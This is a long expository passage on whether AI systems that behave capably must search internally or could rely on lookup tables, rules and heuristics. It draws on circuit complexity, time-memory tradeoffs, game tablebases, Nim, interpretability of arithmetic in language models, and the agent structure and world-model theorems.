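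The attack on ETH illustrates the gap. In late October 2026, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) noted that the AI company Anthropic had released its own proof after OpenAI's. Its author had not checked OpenAI's proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats ETH as refuted and proposes replacing it with a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which allows the exponent to grow slightly more slowly than *n*.

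None of this makes an actual formula easier to solve. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's sharpest proof. For formulas with a bounded number of conditions per variable, the proof guarantees no improvement over trying every assignment unless the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's version, but for formulas with as many conditions as variables, its proven bound beats the best earlier algorithms only from about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

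A lower bound on how fast circuit size grows would have the same weakness. Even if someone proved that satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits, a network with a trillion parameters might still handle every formula that fits in its input. Shannon's count is more useful here because it applies at each input length, including 20 bits.

Aaronson faced this problem when he brought complexity into the debate over lookup tables in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A finite table that passes the Turing test exists in principle, so a skeptic about thinking machines can't say that no program could pass. The skeptic can still object that the table needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. But this objection applies to programs in general only if, in Aaronson's words, "the astronomical lookup table is essentially the best one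 can do." The size of the table doesn't support that strong claim, as Levesque's example of addition shows.

In a footnote, Aaronson acknowledges the tension between a theory of unlimited lengths and a test of limited length. He answers that it may not make sense to extend the test indefinitely, since human conversation is finite. To the extent it does, he wants to know whether the resources needed to pass grow polynomially or exponentially with the test's length. Growth rates are a reasonable way to distinguish kinds of method, but they can't establish whether a given machine uses a table for an hour's conversation. Shieber answers that question without them, by counting how many bits of conversation a store can cover.

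*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) objects instead that a lookup table shows only that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum. The paper also expresses doubt that code which mostly computes, rather than solves, matters to the philosophy of mind. Whether or not that distinction holds, complexity classes do rank methods by the resources they use, not by how they work. An efficient program can't be a complete table, but it could search or follow a procedure that, like the method for two-variable conditions, never compares candidates.

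### What one forward pass can compute

The circuit class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. These circuits may use *threshold gates*, which take any number of bits and output 1 if enough of them are 1. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all its input tokens in parallel, which makes it fast to train on long texts but limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal expect other highly parallel architectures to have similar limits.

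The result includes a uniformity condition, which requires that a program whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can print the circuits. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves a stricter version for transformers with fixed parameters. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to numbers far more precise than anyone could use in practice. Because these transformers use the same parameters for every input length, they can't receive a new bit of advice for each length, so they can't decide the undecidable set of strings described earlier.

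TC⁰ is still a large class that includes multiplying and dividing long numbers and sorting lists. It even allows some internal search, because a circuit can score many candidates in parallel and pick the best. On a board with *m* × *m* squares, there are at most *m*⁴ sequences of one move and one reply. If the rule for scoring a position is simple enough, a constant-depth circuit can apply minimax to all of these sequences.

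TC⁰ probably excludes long chains of steps in which each depends on the one before, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit gate by gate. This exclusion rests on the widely held but unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than P. The bound also describes what happens as inputs grow, so we can't use it to work out how many steps in a row a particular network with 100 layers can manage.

Some chains of steps don't need to run one at a time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied *automata*, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and change state according to a fixed rule. An example is a switch that receives a sequence of instructions, each of which is "flip", "turn off" or "leave alone". Any two neighboring instructions can be combined into one. "Turn off" followed by "flip", for instance, amounts to "turn on". Combining neighbors in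 pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, reduces 1,000 instructions to one in 10 rounds, whereas following them one by one takes 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues prove that a polynomial-size transformer can always reproduce *T* steps of an automaton using a number of layers that grows only with log *T*. For surprisingly many automata, a constant number of layers is enough. In their experiments, transformers usually learned such shortcuts in ordinary training, though the shortcuts could be brittle. So when a network gives the right result of a step-by-step process, we can't conclude that it carried out the steps.

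### Writing out the steps

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to generate intermediate steps, often called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. A network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens runs a million layers in sequence, so the whole answer is not bound by the depth limit on a single pass.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) shows that, without written steps, transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can solve only problems in AC⁰. AC⁰ is like TC⁰ but without threshold gates, and its circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. The paper also shows that with *T* written steps, such transformers can solve any problem that circuits of size *T* can solve.

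One way to achieve this is to write one token for each gate. The earlier circuit for "at least two of three bits are 1" has five gates. On the input 1, 0, 1, the model would write:

1. Second AND third: 0
2. Second OR third: 1
3. First AND the result of step 2: 1
4. (NOT first) AND the result of step 1: 0
5. Step 3 OR step 4: 1

Each line needs only two earlier values and one simple operation, which a few layers can compute. The last line is the answer. The theorem allows the network's width to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so there can be a different network for each length, with advice built in. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

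Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a chain of thought adds little power if its number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length. It adds considerably more on problems that need sequential reasoning if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, these growth rates correspond to roughly 10 and 1,000 steps.

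Written steps let a model try a value, find a contradiction, go back and try another, which would be internal search even though part of it appears in the text. They also allow long calculations that involve no search. Li and colleagues found that writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating circuits, especially for transformers with few layers. In all three tasks, each step follows from the previous one by a fixed rule, with no candidates to compare.

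## Exchanging storage for work at run time

A programmer who converts minimax into a lookup table can stop partway, leaving a program that retrieves some values and searches for the rest. Many practical systems also rely on *amortized computation*, which is work they do once, at construction time, and whose results they reuse on many inputs. For a few problems, researchers can say how much run-time work a given amount of storage saves.

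### Storing only the ends of chains

*Function inversion* means finding an input *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *y*, given a value *y* and a function *f* that is easy to compute. For example, if *f*(*x*) is the encryption of a fixed message under the key *x*, inverting *f* reveals the key and breaks the cipher. With *N* possible inputs, plain search tries up to *N* of them, while a full table stores all *N* inputs sorted by their outputs and finds the right one almost immediately. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, showed how to invert *f* with both storage and search time far below *N*.

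The method is simplest for a *permutation*, a function in which every output comes from exactly one input. Let *f*(*x*) be the remainder when 3*x* is divided by 17, for *x* from 1 to 16. Applying *f* repeatedly, starting from 1, goes through all sixteen numbers:

1 → 3 → 9 → 10 → 13 → 5 → 15 → 11 → 16 → 14 → 8 → 7 → 4 → 12 → 2 → 6 → 1

We cut this cycle into four chains of four steps and store only where each chain starts and ends: (1, 13), (13, 16), (16, 4) and (4, 1). To find the input that gives 8:

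1. Apply *f* to 8 until a stored endpoint turns up: 8 → 7 → 4.
2. Look up the start of the chain that ends at 4, which is 16.
3. Apply *f* from there until 8 turns up: 16 → 14 → 8. The number before 8 is 14, so the answer is 14.

This took four stored pairs and four evaluations of *f*, instead of sixteen rows or up to sixteen trials. For a single cycle of length *N*, about √*N* of each is enough, which is 32,768 when *N* is 2³⁰ (about a billion). At run time, the program just follows the cycle, without comparing possible answers.

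Most functions are less convenient because two inputs can give the same output. Two chains can then merge, after which they cover the same values and waste storage. With *m* chains of *t* steps, each step of a new chain has a chance of about *mt*/*N* of hitting a value already covered, so a collision somewhere along the chain becomes likely once *mt*² reaches *N*. Hellman therefore stops at that size, where about 80 percent of the values are still distinct if *f* behaves like a random function. He then builds about *t* such tables, each with a slightly altered version of *f*, so that chains that merge in one table usually stay apart in the others.

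This takes *mt* stored pairs and *t*² evaluations. For *N* = 2³⁰, the balanced choice is 1,024 tables, each with 1,024 chains of 1,024 steps. For other choices of *m* and *t*, the storage squared multiplied by the time still equals *N*², so halving the storage quadruples the time.

| Stored entries | Evaluations of *f* per answer |
|---|---|
| 2³⁰ (full table) | about 1 |
| 2²² | 2¹⁶ |
| 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ |
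| 2¹⁸ | 2²⁴ |
| None (plain search) | up to 2³⁰ |

This version includes some internal search. A value can match a stored endpoint even though the chain doesn't contain the answer, so the program must test each match as a candidate. Hellman's bound limits these false alarms to at most about one for every two tables, or roughly 500 wrong candidates in all, whereas plain search would reject about half a billion on average.

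Building the tables takes about *N* evaluations, as many as a complete plain search, so the method is worthwhile only if many queries about the same function follow. Because the tables overlap, 1,024 of them find the answer only about 55 percent of the time. Four times as many would find it about 96 percent of the time but would take four times the resources.

Hellman estimated that, after about a year of preparation, a $4 million machine could break the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with 2⁵⁶ keys, for around $10 per key instead of $5,000. A variant of his method, called a rainbow table, became a common tool for cracking passwords. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026) point out in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* that these tables are one reason websites now add random "salt" to passwords, which enlarges the set of inputs the tables would have to cover.

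### How much a better method could save

In 1990, Andrew Yao proved a limit on how much work stored information can save, and illustrated it with a puzzle. *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice* (Nayebi, Aaronson and colleagues, 2014) retells the puzzle. A player inspects *N* boxes, each containing one bit, and takes *m* bits of notes. Someone then asks what is in one of the boxes, and the player may open any box except that one. With 12 boxes and 3 bits of notes, the player can divide the boxes into three groups of four and note whether each group has an odd number of 1s. Opening the other three boxes in that box's group then gives the answer. In general, this strategy opens at most *N*/*m* − 1 boxes (rounding *N*/*m* up), and Yao proved that no strategy can guarantee fewer.

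For permutations, he proved that storage multiplied by the number of evaluations must be at least about *N*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hellman's chains achieve this, so they are close to optimal for permutations. The proof is a counting argument like Shannon's for circuits. If a small store and a few evaluations were always enough to invert a permutation, we could use them to describe the whole permutation in fewer bits than most permutations need. The bound assumes that the program gets information about the permutation only from its store and from evaluating it.

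*Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) notes that for other functions there is a large gap between the best known methods and the proven lower bounds. With *N* = 2³⁰ and a store of 2²⁰, Yao's lower bound is only about 2¹⁰ evaluations, while Hellman's method uses 2²⁰ for a random function. In 1991 Amos Fiat and Moni Naor found a method that works for every function, but with a store of 2²⁰ its guarantee is no better than plain search. With storage and time equal, it needs about 2²²·⁵ (6 million) of each. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul describe a later nonuniform method that would take about 2²⁵ steps with a store of 2²⁰. If the store is much smaller than √*N*, no known method for arbitrary functions clearly beats plain search.

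Raising Yao's bound would be difficult, because any improvement would also give new lower bounds for certain circuits. It has been easier to design programs that approach the bound. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul were the first to match it for arbitrary functions, though only when the program has to answer very quickly. They can shrink a full table by a factor of *t* and answer in time proportional to *t*, for *t* up to about log *N* / log log *N*, which is roughly 6 when *N* is 2³⁰.

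In *Function Inversion Reporting*, Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues (2026) study the harder task of finding *every* input that gives a certain output. Suppose 1,000 inputs give that output, *N* is 2³⁰ and the store is 2²⁴. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the earlier general method takes about 262 million steps, while their method takes about 4.4 million.

### Chess endgames

Chess programs use tables for positions with few pieces and use search for all others. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the seven-piece Syzygy tables in 2018, after five months of computing. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that the tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position.

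Recording a win, draw or loss would take about 1.6 bits per position if the three results were equally common and followed no pattern. The Syzygy files use far fewer bits per position, even though they also contain distances, because the results are regular enough to compress. Endgames with six pieces against one, where the result is usually obvious, take up only 1 percent of the files.

A program may still need a small search to use the tables. One set of files stores the result of each position, and the other stores the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which matters because of chess's fifty-move drawing rule. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, a program needs one probe to get a seven-piece result, plus probes of the six-piece tables if a capture is available. According to the wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, the distance files omit the data for one side to save space, so the program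 may have to look one move ahead to find a distance.

Neither set of files stores moves, so the program has to compare the positions that its legal moves lead to, like the version of the tic-tac-toe program that compared stored scores. This comparison takes far less computation than the search it replaces. In one seven-piece position, for example, Black can delay White's winning capture for 1,034 half-moves (single turns).

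By Shannon's estimate of 10⁴³ chess positions, the seven-piece tables cover only about one in 2 × 10²⁸. They are still useful because players exchange pieces as the game goes on, and a program can stop searching a line of play as soon as it reaches a stored position.

### Distances for Rubik's Cube

Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, used stored information to decide which parts of a search to skip. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable states, far too many to store. Korf instead divided the pieces into three sets (the eight corners, six of the twelve edges, and the other six edges) and stored the fewest moves that would solve each set from every arrangement of its pieces. The three tables, called *pattern databases*, held 173 million numbers in 82 megabytes and took about an hour to build.

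Solving the whole cube also solves its corners, so the stored number for the corners can't be larger than the number of moves the whole cube needs. The same is true of the two stored numbers for the edges, so the program uses the largest of the three. Suppose it is searching for a solution of at most 18 moves and has already made 10. If the corners alone need 9 more, the program abandons this sequence because it would take at least 19 moves. If no sequence succeeds, the program raises the limit by one and starts again.

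Korf found shortest solutions for ten random cubes, six of which needed 18 moves. The hardest required searching about a trillion positions, which takes 17 days at the program's usual speed. He calculated that solving 18-move cubes would take more than 250 years with a simpler estimate based on how far each piece was from its place.

He also suggested that the number of positions explored, multiplied by the number of stored distances, roughly equals the number of states. If each move multiplies the possibilities by *b*, a table with *m* entries contains distances of around log *m* to the base *b*. Using the table removes about that many levels from the search, which divides the work by *m*, so doubling the memory should roughly halve the search. For the ten cubes, this relation predicts an average of about 250 billion positions, and the actual average was 353 billion.

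In *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics*, Holte (2014) explains why this relation is discouraging for larger puzzles. The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, so storage or time must grow exponentially too. But some puzzles have structure that avoids this. In the pancake puzzle, the player sorts a stack by repeatedly flipping its top part. Researchers divided the stack into groups, looked up each group in the same table and added the results. Going from 20 pancakes to 40 made the search 120 times larger, although the number of possible stacks grew by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁹.

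Holte also describes experiments in which a small neural network approximated a pattern database. The network's estimate was too high for only about 2 percent of the entries, and these had to be stored separately.

### Training in place of search

Training can also replace work at run time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained them with AlphaZero, in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of a tree search. He then varied the search size in test games from 1 position to 512.

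On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much run-time compute at the same playing strength. This continued until the search had shrunk to a single position and the network chose moves without looking ahead through the tree. These figures are ratios, and multiplying a whole training run by ten uses far more compute than it saves on one move, so the exchange reduces total compute only over many games. Jones's explanation is that run-time search has to improve play in just one position, while training has to improve it across all of them. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument for expecting learned search.

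The Hex result is five years old and comes from a simple setting, a small board. Recent work on language models finds similar exchanges, but the rate varies. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) compares versions of one 32-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. On math problems designed to mislead, the later versions got the same number of answers right while writing fewer words.

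It can also help to prepare after training but before a question arrives. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), a model receives a document or a body of code and draws useful conclusions from it before anyone asks about it. This cut the computation after the question by a factor of about five at the same accuracy, and it worked best when the question was easy to predict. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), Fang, Voice and colleagues let models retrieve passages from stored training data while answering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this helped about as much as training with five times the compute.

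Extra run-time work is not always worthwhile. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tests models that run some of their layers more than once. For a model with 0.8 billion parameters, after 5 billion tokens of further training, looping helped about as much as 18 percent more training tokens would have. But training took 16 to 25 percent more resources, depending on how they are measured, and looping added work for every token the model processed afterward.

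The amount of work expected at run time can change which model is worth training. Developers often use the "Chinchilla" rule to divide training compute between a larger model and more training text, but the rule leaves out the compute needed to run the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the compute the model uses to attempt each question several times. The best choice is then a much smaller model trained on much more text, because each attempt takes less compute.

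### When limited storage forces run-time work

Suppose a network with a trillion parameters stores 3.6 × 10¹² bits, as the measurements of Morris and colleagues suggest, and has to invert an arbitrary permutation of 2⁵⁶ values. A full table would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ bits, roughly a million times more than the network can hold. By Yao's bound, the network would need on the order of a million evaluations of the permutation per answer. Training could not avoid this as long as evaluating the permutation was the only way to learn more about it at run time.

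The result depends heavily on the permutation being arbitrary. The earlier permutation, which multiplies by 3 and takes the remainder after division by 17, is easy to undo by multiplying by 6 instead, because 3 × 6 is one more than 17. For the output 8, this gives 48, which leaves a remainder of 14, the same answer as before. With a much larger prime in place of 17, undoing the permutation would still need only one stored multiplier. Inverting two permutations of the same size can therefore take a million evaluations for one and a single multiplication for the other, and a limit on storage forces the longer computation only if there is no such shortcut.

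## What follows once a complete table is excluded

One multiplication by 6 undid the last permutation without a table or a search. This is a problem for the third premise of the four-step argument, that a system must search for whatever it has not stored. But nobody expects a system to search when a formula is enough. The game of Nim is a better test because people usually play it by thinking ahead.

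### Three ways to play Nim

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With three heaps of up to 7 counters each, there are 8³ = 512 positions, so a table is easy to make. The player to move can force a win in 448 of them.

A program can also search. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, there are 12 possible first moves and 431,128 different complete games. Minimax can follow every game, or it can store the score of each position it reaches and score only 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions. Both methods find that exactly one first move wins.

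The third method is a rule based on the *exclusive-or* operation. Write the heaps in binary, one above the other. Under each column, write 1 if the column contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise:

```
3    0 1 1
4    1 0 0
5    1 0 1
     -----
     0 1 0
```

If the bottom row is all zeros, the player to move loses against good play. Here the middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the player can win by making that number even. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column. Changing this 1 to 0 turns 011 into 001, so the winning move is to reduce 3 to 1.

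The rule works because any move from an all-even position changes exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd. From any other position, a player can choose a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flip its digits in every odd column. The heap gets smaller, because the leftmost digit that changes goes from 1 to 0, and every column becomes even. A player who does this every turn eventually takes the last counter, since the empty position is all even. Charles Bouton published the rule with a proof in 1901. The proof covers every position, so a player who uses the rule never has to look ahead.

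If each heap can hold any number of counters below 2²⁰ (about a million), there are 2⁶⁰ positions, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Even at one bit per position, a table would need about 320,000 times the measured capacity of a trillion-parameter network. The rule needs only 40 gates to compute the bottom row, two per column, and 19 more to check whether any column is odd. A circuit that also outputs the winning move takes fewer than 300. The complete table is therefore too large, but a machine that played perfectly might be applying the rule rather than searching.

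The rule does not require trial and error, though a program could use a very small search to apply it. It might apply the bottom row, 010, to each heap in turn (3 becomes 1, 4 becomes 6, 5 becomes 7) and keep the only one of the three results that makes a heap smaller. But the program can avoid this search by going straight to a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column, as the 300-gate circuit does.

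### Direct and amortized optimization

A programmer could run minimax on many Nim positions and train a neural network to output the same moves. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes what such a network does from what minimax does. For each problem, a *direct* optimizer chooses the output that does best on a specific objective, as a planner does when it scores possible courses of action. During training, an *amortized* optimizer uses examples as evidence to select a mapping from problems to solutions. It then applies that mapping to new problems.

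Direct optimization is close to internal search. A LessWrong post about Millidge's distinction notes that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer, the learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues defined. But direct optimization doesn't always require search, because a program can sometimes maximize an objective by formula. For example, *x*(10 − *x*) is largest at *x* = 5, which a program can get from the symmetry of the expression without trying any values.

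The term "amortized" is less informative about mechanism. The Nim network has learned a mapping from positions to moves, but it could compute that mapping with a partial table, some rules of thumb, the exclusive-or rule, or even a small search.

Systems can also combine the two kinds of optimization. An Alignment Forum version of the same post gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at Go. Its learned networks helped it skip unpromising branches of its search, and search can in turn provide better examples for training the networks.

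### Arithmetic from partial rules

A *heuristic* is a rule that helps in some cases and may fail in others. Two heuristics work in many positions of three-heap Nim when the heaps are small. One is to take the whole third heap when the other two are equal. The other is to cut the larger heap down to match the smaller when one heap is empty and the other two differ. With heaps of up to 7, these solve 280 of the 448 positions where the player to move can win. They don't cover the other 168, such as 3, 4, 5. With heaps below 2²⁰, they apply to only about one position in 175,000.

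In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic by combining many partial rules. They studied four models with up to 70 billion parameters and report most fully on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number and the answer was a single token (0 to 1,000 for Llama3-8B), so the model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass, without writing out any steps.

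To find which parts of the model contributed to its answers, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the original answer less likely, the component contributed to it. Most of the effect came from the *MLP layers*, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately. A few *attention heads*, which move information between positions, also contributed. When the researchers set all the other components to their average outputs, the model kept 96 percent of its performance by their measure.

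They then patched individual neurons. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to recognizable patterns. One becomes active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron supports answers that end in 8, and a third supports answers below 165. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, gets support from all three.

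The researchers sorted the important neurons into types, such as those that respond when the first number is even. They could classify 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on prompts where that type's pattern applied, and by less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several types that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't apply.

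They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. Heuristics already explained most of the arithmetic in the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, so the heuristics did not seem to have replaced an earlier method. On the prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong, many heuristics applied, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support than on the prompts it got right.

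Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. They acknowledge that people chose the categories, and that a model which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that models add using periodic features, which record where a number falls in a repeating cycle. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as part of a larger mechanism. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued for something closer to a single algorithm, in which models represent numbers on a helix and manipulate it to add. So researchers still disagree about how unified the method is.

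None of these accounts describes a search. The model scores every possible answer and outputs one with a high score, but so does any network that classifies images. The scores come from patterns in the question, and the model never takes a candidate such as 158, adds 68 and checks whether the total is 226.

The table compares the methods on the same game.

| Method | What it has before the game | What it does with 3, 4, 5 | Main weakness |
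|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | A move for every position up to 7, 7, 7 | Finds the matching row | Has no move if a heap is larger than 7 |
| Heuristics | The two partial rules | Neither rule applies, so it guesses | Misses 168 of the 448 winnable positions |
| Compact rule | Exclusive-or | Makes the odd column even | May be wrong if the rules of Nim change |
| Search | The rules of Nim | Scores the positions it could lead to | Takes much longer with large heaps |
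| Mixture | The rules of Nim and the two heuristics | Looks ahead until a heuristic applies | Saves little if heuristics rarely apply |

### The agent structure problem

AI safety researchers have asked a more general version of the question. *Agent structure problem*, an introductory page, describes a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behavior probably has agent-like structure. Agent-like behavior means, roughly, bringing about a goal reliably in many circumstances. Agent-like structure means having something like a model of the world, a goal, and a process that uses the model to choose actions that serve the goal. Scott Garrabrant raised the question in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it.

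Lookup tables are the standard counterexample to inferring internal search from behavior, since a big enough table could behave like any agent. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) asks when the inference might still hold. One candidate condition is a limit on *description length*, the number of bits needed to write the system down as a program. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from a fellowship that Altair ran, explains why this would help. A table with enough entries is longer than a program that computes the same function, even if a programmer compresses the entries as efficiently as possible.

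In the comments on *Ruling out lookup tables*, a reader asks about a program that first computes something simple from the input and then looks up the result. The reply accepts that there is a spectrum, but proposes that a real table has an identifiable row for each input, even after compression. A Nim program, for example, could compute the exclusive-or of the heap sizes and then look up whether that value means a win or a loss. With heaps below 2²⁰, each table entry would cover 2⁴⁰ positions, so no position would have its own row. By this test, the program is not a lookup table for Nim, although its last step is a lookup.

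A limit on description length therefore excludes the table but allows both the exclusive-or rule and minimax, which are short programs. A stricter limit would not favor minimax, because the rule is at least as short. If winning at Nim counts as agent-like behavior, the conjecture fails even with the limit when Nim is the only environment. A version that could be true would need environments so varied that no narrow rule works in all of them.

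Altair acknowledges that there is no theorem yet, nor even a conjecture in the mathematical sense, because nobody has settled the definitions. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* makes a small start by modeling policies as machines with finitely many states and proving that those meeting certain standards of robustness must share a structural feature. This lets us infer some structure from behavior, but it is far from showing that a system plans.

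### What an agent's choices reveal

A much stronger theorem concerns world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the systems people call world models. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model precisely as an approximation of the environment's *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state. They proved that anyone can recover these probabilities from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent.

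The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent accepts goals made of a sequence of subgoals, each of which it must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
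- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

The extraction procedure gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose pressing a button in a hallway opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to learn this number from the agent's behavior. We give the agent a goal that it meets if it first steps left and the door then opens on at most *k* of ten presses, or if it first steps right and the door then opens on more than *k*. The agent can't influence the door, so it should choose the likelier outcome, and its first step reveals which one it chose.

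| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

We raise *k* until the agent switches from right to left. A perfect agent switches at *k* = 7. We then subtract one half from this value and divide by the number of presses, which gives 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. An agent with *δ* = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so its choices are less informative. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

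If *p* is the true probability, the theorem guarantees an estimate with an error of at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Each press adds two subgoals to the first step, so ten presses make a goal of depth 21. For *p* = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.14. With a hundred presses (depth 201), it falls to about 0.05, or 0.065 if *δ* = 0.5. So an agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it pursues long enough goals.

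The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be inferred about the transition probabilities from such agents. For instance, if every action led to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, any choice would be optimal, whatever those probabilities were.

One experiment tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171, for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, with 10,000 steps and depths of 200 or more. The error fell even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Because the agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim about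 agents built without one.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state, provided *δ* is below one half. The extension to agents that can't see the full state is a little odd because its goals have no deadlines, so after the first step the agent can move at random until it has made all the required attempts. It might achieve a goal without detecting that it had. Cifuentes notes that rewarding speed might make the result false.

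### A table indexed by goals

The theorem constrains the agent's actions but not how the agent produces them. A table that lists an action for every goal and situation would therefore satisfy it. For the door, the table would have ten rows for the first step, one for each value of *k* from 0 to 9. Seven would contain "right" and three "left". No row contains the number 0.7 or 0.65, but anyone who finds where the entries change can calculate the estimate.

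So "contains a world model" means that the information can be extracted from the agent's choices. The agent need not have a part that represents the probabilities explicitly and uses them. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model but do not prove that the agent plans with it.

A complete table is impossible because it would need too many entries. The test environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so a single subgoal can specify any of 2¹⁰⁰ sets of them. With three choices of timing, that makes about 3.8 × 10³⁰ subgoals. A goal can offer a choice among any number of these, so even at depth 1 there are around 2 to the power of 3.8 × 10³⁰ ways to write a goal. Cifuentes showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough to extract a model. The number of these goals grows exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially, but a table for them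 would still be far too large.

But the extraction procedure uses very few of these goals. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With ten questions about each, storing the first steps takes 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. To carry out the goals, the agent also needs to return to the right state each time. The proof uses fixed directions for this, with one stored action for each pair of current state and destination, or 400 entries. A small store of first steps and directions, with a counter to track progress, would be enough to give the procedure its answers.

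An agent that did store the probabilities explicitly could also avoid search. The best switching point for *k* always differs by at most one from the number of presses multiplied by *p*. For the door, that product is 10 × 0.7 = 7. The agent could calculate the product, compare it with *k* and step left or right accordingly, and its choice would be optimal or nearly optimal every time. It would use a world model without generating any plans. A program can also search without modeling any environment, as when it factors a number by trying one divisor after another.

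### The case for search under a size limit

The best argument for search combines a limit on size with tasks that keep changing. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of it in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Some tasks require very complex behavior, while training tends to favor simple systems. This favors a compressed policy that exploits the general structure of the task instead of memorizing what to do in each case. An optimizer is such a policy because it needs only an objective and a procedure for finding actions that score well, and it saves more space as the task becomes more complex.

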